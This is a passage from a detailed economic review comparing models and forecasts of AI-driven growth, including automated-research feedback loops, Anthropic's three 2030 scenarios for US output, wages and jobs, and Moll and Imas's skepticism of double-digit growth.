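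The simulation fits current investment badly. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Allowing for investors' doubts and the benefits developers can't capture lowers this to about 15%, but actual spending in 2026 is only around 1%. Epoch AI takes the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. I think it is better evidence that the model makes full automation too certain or too cheap, since investors have a strong incentive to seek returns this large. Epoch AI's report on its 2025 work listed fitting the model to real-world data as still to be done.

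### Doubts about growth on this scale

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, found 30% growth very unlikely and thinks history is a poor guide to such a jump. Davidson compares growth rates by ratio, so he treats a rise from 3% to 30% as similar to the earlier rise from 0.3% to 3%. Jones replies that the ratio depends on very uncertain estimates of ancient growth, and would be infinite if growth had once been zero. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss modern growth. His answer is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it provides little evidence for it.

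Jones's more practical objection is that many things people want don't improve much when machines multiply. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but putting more of them on the road wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might cause more traffic jams. Faster travel would require new kinds of vehicles and infrastructure for them, and airlines and pilots would have reasons to resist the change. AI could help invent the vehicles, but research also has bottlenecks. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

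Davidson replies that output could rise greatly without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world income, so raising everyone to that level would require more of what exists today. Jones points out that poor countries already fail to use much of the available technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson hasn't shown how AI would solve those problems. Jones does find 30% growth more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than for a century.

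Clancy gives a 10 to 20% chance of growth at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu gives 65%. Clancy thinks no single obstacle would be enough to prevent such growth, but he expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that need time to grow, jobs that nobody has recorded in a form AI can learn from, and audiences who want to see human performers. Some of the extra intelligence would also go into contests where rivals' efforts cancel out, as when two companies use AI to advertise against each other. Industries without such obstacles could improve explosively, but Baumol's cost disease would shrink their share of GDP.

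Besiroglu thinks companies would find ways around many of these delays. They could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the failure and building another. AI could also make experiments more informative and replace some with simulations. Clancy considers these replies speculative, since each could fail for reasons nobody can yet foresee.

Clancy also argues that automation has been compatible with steady growth for a century. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the displaced researchers move to the tasks that remain. If those tasks take 1% more work each year because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Growth would speed up only if automation became much faster or machines could do everything.

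Besiroglu agrees, and expects AI to bring faster automation because one system can learn many tasks and computing power can grow much faster than the number of engineers. The computing used to train AI systems had grown about 100-million-fold in the decade before their 2023 debate, but Clancy notes that economic growth hadn't increased as a result. That is a good reason not to treat computing power as a measure of economic effect, but it doesn't test Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, because the AI systems of that decade couldn't replace most workers.

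## Davidson and co-authors' model of automated research

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires AI that can do most or all human work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that much less automation can be enough in their model if some of the automated work is research. Automating 13% of the tasks that people now do can suffice. They call growth explosive when it keeps accelerating, rather than when it reaches 30% a year, so an economy growing at 3% could qualify.

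### How ideas drive growth

The paper uses a semi-endogenous growth model, which explains growth by the ideas researchers find but takes the growth in the number of researchers as given. Erdil and Besiroglu think it's hard to tell from the evidence which growth theory is right, though this one explains both ancient and modern growth relatively well.

The central equation is the idea production function, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take from a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

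yearly improvement in technology = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort and A is the level of technology. λ is the percentage increase in discoveries from 1% more research effort at a given time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, R^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

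Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that ideas are getting harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors. Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole American economy, their figures imply a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. The ratio λ/β is then 0.32, the same return to research that Erdil and Besiroglu use.

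Suppose research effort grows just fast enough to improve technology by 1% a year, and a country then doubles its effort once, on top of that growth. With these values, technology at first improves by 2% a year. But each advance makes the next one harder, so the rate falls to about 1.3% after 22 years and continues to fall towards 1%. Technology ends up 25% better than it would have been (2^0.32), which is a level effect.

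### When AI supplies the research effort

The extra growth fades in that example because better technology doesn't create more researchers. AI could change this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can buy more computers.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reduced the question to one equation, in which a machine's capability determines how fast that capability improves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the outcome depends on one parameter. If returns are decreasing, growth slows towards zero, but if they are increasing, capability becomes infinite after a finite time, which economists call a singularity.

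For example, suppose λ is 1, AI researchers do all the research on AI software, and the software's efficiency takes a year to double the first time. If 1% more research effort eventually improves the software by 1.25%, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The tenth doubling takes about three and a half months, and the modeled efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If 1% more effort eventually improves the software by 0.8% instead, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost five years.

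*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a practical reason why the process might stop short of this. A singularity requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the faster example, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days. If developers still needed three months to train a new model and put it to work, progress would already be slower than the equation predicts. It could keep accelerating for some time without ever approaching a singularity.

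### The loops between software, chips and output

Davidson and his co-authors extend the single equation to an economy with several sectors. Better software and better chips make AI workers cheaper, and those workers then do research in every sector. AI also raises output, part of which pays for more computing power.

To find the condition for explosive growth, Davidson and co-authors measure how much a 1% rise in one stock, such as software, speeds up the growth of each of the others. They arrange these numbers in a matrix. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. Roughly, this means that 1% more AI labour has to produce more than another 1% of AI labour once its effects have worked through the economy.

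The table applies a simplified version of this test. It assumes that 1% more research effort eventually improves chips by 5% (as Bloom's semiconductor figures imply), software by 1% and technology in general by 0.32%. The first two columns assume equal automation in every sector.

| Extra AI labour produced by a 1% increase, through | AI does 10% of tasks | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks |
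|---|---|---|---|
| better chips | 0.50% | 1.00% | 0.25% |
| better software | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| higher output, which buys more chips | 0.15% | 0.31% | 0.08% |
| Total | 0.75% | 1.51% | 1.33% |

When AI does 10% of tasks, the original 1% produces another 0.75%, which produces 0.56%, and so on. The additions shrink, so AI labour ends up about 4% higher and growth returns to its earlier rate. When AI does 20% of tasks, each addition is larger than the last. The threshold between shrinking and growing additions in this version is 13.3%, close to the 13% that Davidson and colleagues report.

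Chips provide most of the feedback because they have shown the weakest diminishing returns. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. Growth also rises steeply just below the threshold, since automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate.

In the paper's headline result, which corresponds to the last column, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and AI does 5% of the work elsewhere. In a University of Virginia profile, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek says it could take as little as three years. Both figures apply only after AI research has been fully automated, so neither is a forecast of when a singularity will come. If the loops are only slightly stronger than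 the threshold, acceleration could take many decades to become dramatic.

In the table, software research reproduces exactly 1% by itself, so the result depends heavily on that estimate. If it were 0.6%, the total would be 0.93% and growth wouldn't explode. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the inputs to AI research have roughly tripled each year. Estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a leading model. The return to research could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, a range consistent with either outcome.

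Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it above 1 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and conclude that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power. But they measure research effort by the number of human researchers. Computing power for experiments was also growing quickly, so they probably attribute to researchers some progress that came from more computing power.

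The 13% threshold has a different weakness. Davidson and his co-authors get it by setting σ at 1, which removes the weak links that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. At the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950, machines took over about 13% of the remaining human tasks every eight years, yet growth did not explode. The comparison is loose because most of those machines couldn't do research or improve as fast as AI, but it is a good reason not to take the 13% literally. Davidson and his co-authors also consider bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation matters more than any fixed share.

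### Experiments, laboratories and computing power

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, analyses how much AI could speed up any field of research. The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI does, its productivity at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as weak links.

EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that Jones and his co-authors have since estimated the possible gains by field. If AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Broad adoption of current AI could double research output in some fields.

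These would be enormous gains for science, but they needn't make growth accelerate indefinitely. If research output in every field quadrupled and then rose no faster than before, American technology would eventually be about 56% better than it would otherwise have been (4^0.32 ≈ 1.56). This is again a level effect, though it could raise growth noticeably for decades.

Computer science has the largest potential gain and is the field whose advances could improve AI itself. But AI researchers need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers but the same computers, most of the researchers could spend their time waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how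 well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

Some discoveries may also be of little use without more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues find that improvements in AI methods have mostly helped very large training runs. An automated laboratory might therefore find better methods quickly but have to wait for new data centres before benefiting from them.

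### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, to estimate whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. One point on the index is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, or roughly 15% better software. With a return to research of 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

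Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per index point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineering productivity, and 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about a fourfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4% a point. People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them, and AI research involves much more than coding. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain as the 9% figure. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year while research inputs triple, the threshold falls to about 7%. By this calculation, the loop was probably still too weak, but AI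 progress could have been close to the threshold.

AI's contribution is growing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures don't measure progress directly, since engineers can write more code without making a better model, and OpenAI's figure measures an input to research.

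In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that METR has also reported that Anthropic's rate of improvement on important measures roughly doubled. If the doubling lasts, it would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than any survey. Hanson lists other explanations, including a one-time jump, companies training their models to do well on the tests, and a shift of computing power to a different kind of training.

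Higher spending could also explain part of it. EconoTimes describes a chart in which an index tracked by METR rose by 6.58 points for every $1 billion of AI spending in 2024, but by 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. That fits with ideas getting harder to find, although AI spending is a poor measure of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to run randomised trials that measure how much a more capable model speeds up research, and to publish how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI workers. Without those figures, outsiders can only guess how strong the feedback loop is.

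### From better AI to a richer economy

Even a strong feedback loop inside AI companies might raise GDP only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI improves fastest at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it could become much better at these without learning to manage a building site.

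Acceleration could fade within AI research for a similar reason. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version can only double its speed. AI that is good at this kind of optimisation could bring a burst of progress that would end once the easy improvements ran out. A narrow system could also discover a better way for AI to learn from a few examples, and the gains would spread to many other kinds of work.

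Hanson doubts that the gains will spread soon. He points out that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although he would expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. This is weak evidence, because better tools can reduce total spending on programmers when customers don't want much more software. His broader point is more persuasive. He argues that a country wouldn't get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice, because demand for it is too small.

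Companies would also have to put the new ideas to use. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and co-authors argue that the economic effects may depend on two thresholds, one for AI's competence at individual tasks and one for coordination within firms. Competence alone may gradually change wages, prices and the division of work between people and AI, but leave the structure of industries largely unchanged. Once AI agents coordinate well enough, employment, wages and the dominance of large firms could change abruptly.

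*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how this can happen in a model. If AI raises productivity by the same proportion in small and large firms, firms have no reason to grow as long as their mix of people and machines stays the same. Better coordination gives them a reason to grow because they lose less when they add workers. Past a critical point, production moves from many small firms to a few very large ones, though some small firms staffed by people may survive.

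For now, coordination seems to be the harder part. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, the business professor Ethan Mollick reports that executives describe teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive with AI. Their companies as a whole have not had comparable gains. The small teams have intruded on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, causing infighting and leaving managers unsure how to coordinate everyone's work. These figures are anecdotes from companies that adopted AI aggressively, so the typical gain is probably smaller. But the same coordination problem could slow the spread of new technology from an automated laboratory, since other companies would have to reorganise before they could use it.

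## Anthropic's three scenarios for the US economy in 2030

Korinek, who helped build the model of automated research, and Charles Jones, whose work on weak links points to slow growth, are two of the five economists behind Anthropic's September 2026 study. Korinek and colleagues ask what would happen to American output, wages and jobs by 2030 if AI could do a given amount of work and companies adopted it at a given speed. They answer for three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. Readers can enter their own assumptions in an online tool, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

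### Two groups of workers and a limited supply of machines

The model divides workers into two groups. The first is people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62.4% of American workers. The second is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. In the model, AI can help with or take over tasks only in the first group.

This division is crude. It counts registered nurses as cognitive workers because they belong to the official category of healthcare practitioners, but Anthropic's web page gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced coders might move into.

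Firms adopt AI one instance of a task at a time, so a law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. If AI helps a lawyer review a contract, the work still belongs to labour, but if AI reviews it alone, the work moves to capital, which here includes computers and software. Firms then need more capital, which takes time to build, so its rental price rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in this price brings in 3% more capital.

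The lawyer who loses work has to look for another job, most likely outside cognitive work. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job moves between cognitive and other work. Employers outside cognitive work also create openings gradually, so unemployment rises while people wait.

### The five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of five numbers.

| Input, for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
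|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The logarithms correspond to productivity gains of 35%, 57% and 123%. In the extreme scenario, a worker or machine using AI does 2.2 times as much work, which cuts the cost of each task by 55%. Korinek and colleagues also assume that displaced workers find it harder to change occupations in the substantial and extreme scenarios.

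The first three inputs, multiplied by labour's 60% share of income, give the approximate gain in TFP. This is the same kind of sum as Acemoglu's:

Modest: 20% × 20% × 0.30 × 60% = 0.7%

Substantial: 30% × 40% × 0.45 × 60% = 3.2%

Extreme: 50% × 60% × 0.80 × 60% = 14.4%

The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The larger gains shrink a little because the tasks that become cheaper take up a smaller share of spending.

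The modest scenario's inputs and result are very close to Acemoglu's, but he expects the gain to take ten years. The MIT Stone Center calculates that, averaged over the six years from 2024, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial one and 2.10 in the third. Even the substantial scenario's average is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points. But growth rises steeply over the period, and in the last year of the substantial scenario TFP grows by 2.3%, which is 1.3 points more than without AI.

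All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it in 10% of the instances of those tasks, so it plays a part in 1.4% of the economy's work. Over the next three and a half years, that share has to grow about threefold to reach the modest scenario's 2030 value, ninefold for the substantial scenario and 21-fold for the extreme one.

The starting values are rough. The 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude at work, while the 2030 values come from ratings of what AI could do, so part of the rise from 14% to 20% or 30% may reflect the change of measure. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for few of their tasks. These weaknesses affect the path to 2030 more than the 2030 results,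 which depend on the values assumed for that year.

### Why GDP rises by more than productivity

In the three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, more than twice the TFP gain in each case. Most of the difference comes from investment. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3% larger, and since capital earns 40% of income, this adds about 0.9% to the TFP gain of 0.7%. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger, which adds about 5.5% to the TFP gain of 3.1%, and higher unemployment then reduces GDP slightly.

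Aghion and Bunel multiplied TFP gains by only about 1.5 to allow for investment. The multiple is larger in Anthropic's scenarios because automation moves whole tasks from people to machines. A company that gives its staff a better spreadsheet may need no more computers than before, but one that replaces its staff with AI has to rent enough computing power to do all their work. So the fourth input, the share of AI use that replaces workers, hardly changes TFP but greatly affects GDP.

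In the year before January 2030, GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% in the three scenarios. If the last rate continued, the economy would double every four and a half years. The model gives little reason to expect that, because it limits AI to cognitive occupations, which account for 62.4% of work. In the extreme scenario, AI already does 30% of all work by 2030, so its share could only about double, and growth would eventually slow unless robots took over physical work too.

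Even the extreme scenario's 15.4% growth is below what Epoch AI's GATE model can produce at a similar level of automation, partly because AI in that scenario cuts the cost of a task by about half instead of making it almost free.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

The effects on workers differ far more between the two groups than the averages suggest.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
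|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

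Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8% and wages would grow by about 1.7% a year. Because of that growth, wages for cognitive work that are 11.5% below the no-AI path are only slightly lower than in mid-2026.

Wages outside cognitive work rise because of weak links. If AI makes it much cheaper to design a building and obtain permits, developers start more projects, but each still needs electricians and bricklayers. With σ at 0.5, companies can't easily make up for a shortage of electricians with more designs. Displaced office workers could ease the shortage by retraining quickly, but in the extreme scenario they can't. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in that scenario and fewer than half of them find new ones.

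Cognitive employment falls partly because of the same value of σ. Suppose AI helps accountants work faster and makes their services cheaper. Customers buy more accounting, but not enough to keep every accountant busy. Some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. With σ above 1, AI assistance would increase demand for cognitive workers, although full automation of other tasks could still reduce it.

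In the extreme scenario, GDP is about 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is about 45% instead of 60%, so workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer worth about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They know of no precedent for a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

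The model probably understates what displaced workers lose. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a lawyer who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as an experienced electrician. Studies find that displaced workers take pay cuts of 10 to 20% in their new jobs, with the largest losses among people who change occupation.

### Why faster research adds less than one percent

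Research contributes very little by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, research spending is a set share of GDP that starts at 3.5% in 2024 and rises slowly with or without AI. When AI makes the economy larger, the research budget grows in proportion. A budget about a third larger raises the growth rate of ideas by somewhat less than a third, because ideas get harder to find. In the extreme scenario, that growth rate rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year.

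An extra 0.35 points a year has little time to build up before 2030, especially because most of the increase comes near the end of the period. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the three scenarios is 0.07%, 0.20% and 0.61% larger than it would have been without AI. If the research budget stayed at its higher 2030 level, the extreme scenario's gain would reach about 10%, but only after decades.

The result depends on a narrow view of how AI affects research. In the model, better technology doesn't improve AI or automate new tasks, so the feedback loops in Davidson and his co-authors' model can't start. Korinek and colleagues treat their figures as a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they underestimated AI's effect on technological progress.

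Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, because AI could hardly become capable enough by 2030 otherwise. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume the results of self-improvement when choosing their inputs and do not calculate whether it would happen, so their small figure for research is not evidence against a rapid acceleration of AI progress.

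### If capital is harder to add

Anthropic's web page presents rising average wages as one of the study's main findings, but the paper's alternative runs show that this result depends on how easily the economy can add machines.

| Extra capital when its rental price rises by 1% | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
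| 3% (main scenarios) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited, at an unchanged price | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Wages can fall because workers and owners of capital have to share a fixed productivity gain:

60% × rise in wages + 40% × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ TFP gain

In the substantial scenario, the TFP gain is about 3.2%. If capital is hard to add, its rental price rises by nearly 10%, and 40% of that increase exceeds the TFP gain, so wages have to fall to make up the difference. In the extreme scenario, wages end up lower than in 2026.

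Korinek and colleagues defend their main assumption by arguing that companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise money worldwide. They acknowledge that it implies more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. If power stations or chip factories held up construction, the first row could be closer to the truth. The model also leaves out that interest rates tend to rise when growth is fast, which could push up the return on capital and leave less for wages. So the claim that average wages would rise is much less secure than the claim that GDP would.

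Workers do especially badly when automation saves little money. In one run, AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but 90% of its use replaces workers, no new tasks appear and capital is hard to add. GDP is still 7.2% higher, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain, compared with roughly a third in the extreme scenario.

The unemployment figures also depend on how fast cognitive wages adjust, which is uncertain. The main scenarios assume that each year cognitive pay moves halfway to the level at which displaced cognitive workers would find work. If pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, total unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay adjusted very slowly, cognitive wages would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but total unemployment would be 15.2%. Korinek and colleagues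 say economists don't agree on the speed of adjustment. The 11.9% figure is therefore one point in a wide range, though cognitive workers lose heavily across all of it.

### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, its use at work, the time it saves, whether it would replace workers and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job. It randomly assigned each person to answer about either 2027 or 2030. Korinek and colleagues entered the 2030 answers into their model.

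The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. Respondents' answers imply a median GDP gain of 8.6% and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. But the implied GDP gains range from 3% to 19% across the middle half of respondents, and about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Around 30% expected AI to save no time even on suitable tasks, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

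Respondents weren't asked to forecast GDP, so these aren't GDP forecasts. The results also come only from the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The conversion from answers to inputs is somewhat arbitrary, because each of the eight tasks counts as about 12% of all knowledge work, whether it is writing routine emails or making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

Answers to another survey question imply a much smaller effect. Cognitive workers said that, by 2030, AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their own working hours, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. Using 27% for all cognitive work would mean AI affects about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario. Workers may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, or they may know of difficulties that a list of tasks leaves out. Either way, the match with the substantial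 scenario is weak evidence for that scenario.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the study describes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made predictions that resemble the extreme scenario. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* reports that Amodei had warned of unemployment of 10 to 20%, and Moll and Imas quote him saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. The extreme scenario reaches 11.9% unemployment and 15.4% growth by assuming extraordinary progress and adoption, so it is not evidence for his predictions.

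In a June 2026 policy framework, published before the study, Anthropic (2026) described the central challenge as sharing the gains from AI widely rather than stimulating growth. On the web page, the company draws the same conclusion from the extreme scenario, which assumes large gains.

The calculations themselves show less sign of bias. Korinek and colleagues start from productivity gains of 35 to 57%, based on field trials and evidence from leading firms, rather than the roughly fivefold gain estimated from conversations with Claude. The reviewers included Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti, whom Anthropic did not ask to endorse the conclusions. The reviewers' comments led Korinek and colleagues to let the return on capital rise and the two groups' wages diverge, which made the results less favorable to AI. Peter McCrory, a co-author and Anthropic economist, had also written an essay in July that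 Fortune (2026) reads as undermining the size and timing of Amodei's original warning. Readers who distrust the inputs can change them, which is a better safeguard than independent authorship would be.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model calculates how much the economy can produce and assumes that all of it will be bought. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that large job losses would normally reduce consumer spending and damage the economy further. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters most in the extreme scenario, where unemployment would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis even without counting any fall in spending. But the model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which could keep employment higher for a while.

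The scenarios also leave out advances in robotics, which are the main reason they stop at 2030. Robots could raise output further by taking over physical tasks. They would also compete with the electricians and builders whose wages rise most in the model, and could take the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

Korinek and colleagues also exclude recessions, financial crises, political responses and catastrophic risks. Gizmodo suggests the outcomes missing from Anthropic's chart are probably as noteworthy as those on it. That is a fair warning about the web page's reassuring tone, but a model of wages and investment would be poorly suited to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

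The scenarios also have no probabilities, which is a more practical problem. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Readers may assume the substantial scenario is the most likely just because it is in the middle, but nothing in the study supports that.

The inputs also needn't rise together. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that he expects AI to improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think. Combining the extreme scenario's abilities and productivity gains with the modest scenario's rate of use gives a TFP gain of about 4.8% (50% × 20% × 0.80 × 60%). This is about a third of the extreme scenario's gain and closer to the substantial scenario's. Slow adoption could therefore keep the effect moderate even if AI became extremely capable.

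According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The effect on GDP will take longer to see, because almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, and a recession or another shock could hide the early signs. The share of work that people do with AI should be a better early indicator. It rises from 1.4% to 12% by 2030 in the substantial scenario, but only to 4% in the modest one.

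## Moll and Imas's bet against double-digit growth

Some of the people building AI expect growth rates that Korinek and colleagues reach only in their extreme scenario. Dario Amodei said in *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended on X "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the post.

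Moll and Imas answer these predictions in their September 2026 essay. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet tens of thousands of dollars on a similar claim.

### The insiders' reasoning

Amodei starts with what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields. In Aschenbrenner's more detailed account, AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people. It then directs factories, using human workers at first and robots later, and a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu put much the same argument into equations.

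Moll and Imas read Douglas's advice as a prediction of 100% growth a year. His words could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would require 15% a year, or three, which would require 23%. Even these rates would be extraordinary, but anyone checking later whether he was right would need to know which rate he meant.

The insiders forecast much lower growth in the short term. Musk guessed in September 2026 that American growth would exceed 3.3% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). That is well above the 1.9 to 2.5% that Wall Street banks expect, but nearly all the acceleration he endorsed would have to come after 2027.

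Jack Clark told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* traces the figure to Anthropic's extreme scenario, which is not a prediction. Clark agreed the figure sounded far-fetched, but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. The figure also depends on very fast adoption, which better technology doesn't guarantee.

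### A capabilities explosion without a growth explosion

Moll and Imas accept the insiders' view of the technology. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, and link to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also accept that explosive growth is possible in economic theory. Once machines can replace workers, a slight extension of the undergraduate Solow model produces explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that AI typically speeds growth by letting capital "self-replicate", and speeds it further if capital can also "self-improve" through research.

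Moll and Imas object that these models make five assumptions about the real world, all of which have to hold for double-digit growth: automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, customers and investors support the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of it, and automated research makes technology improve explosively.

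That is too strict for a short period of fast growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's basic calculation, output grows by 30% a year with no improvement in technology. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% even though AI is confined to cognitive occupations and faster research adds almost nothing. The claim is more convincing for sustained double-digit growth, since growth in that scenario would slow once AI had taken over most cognitive work.

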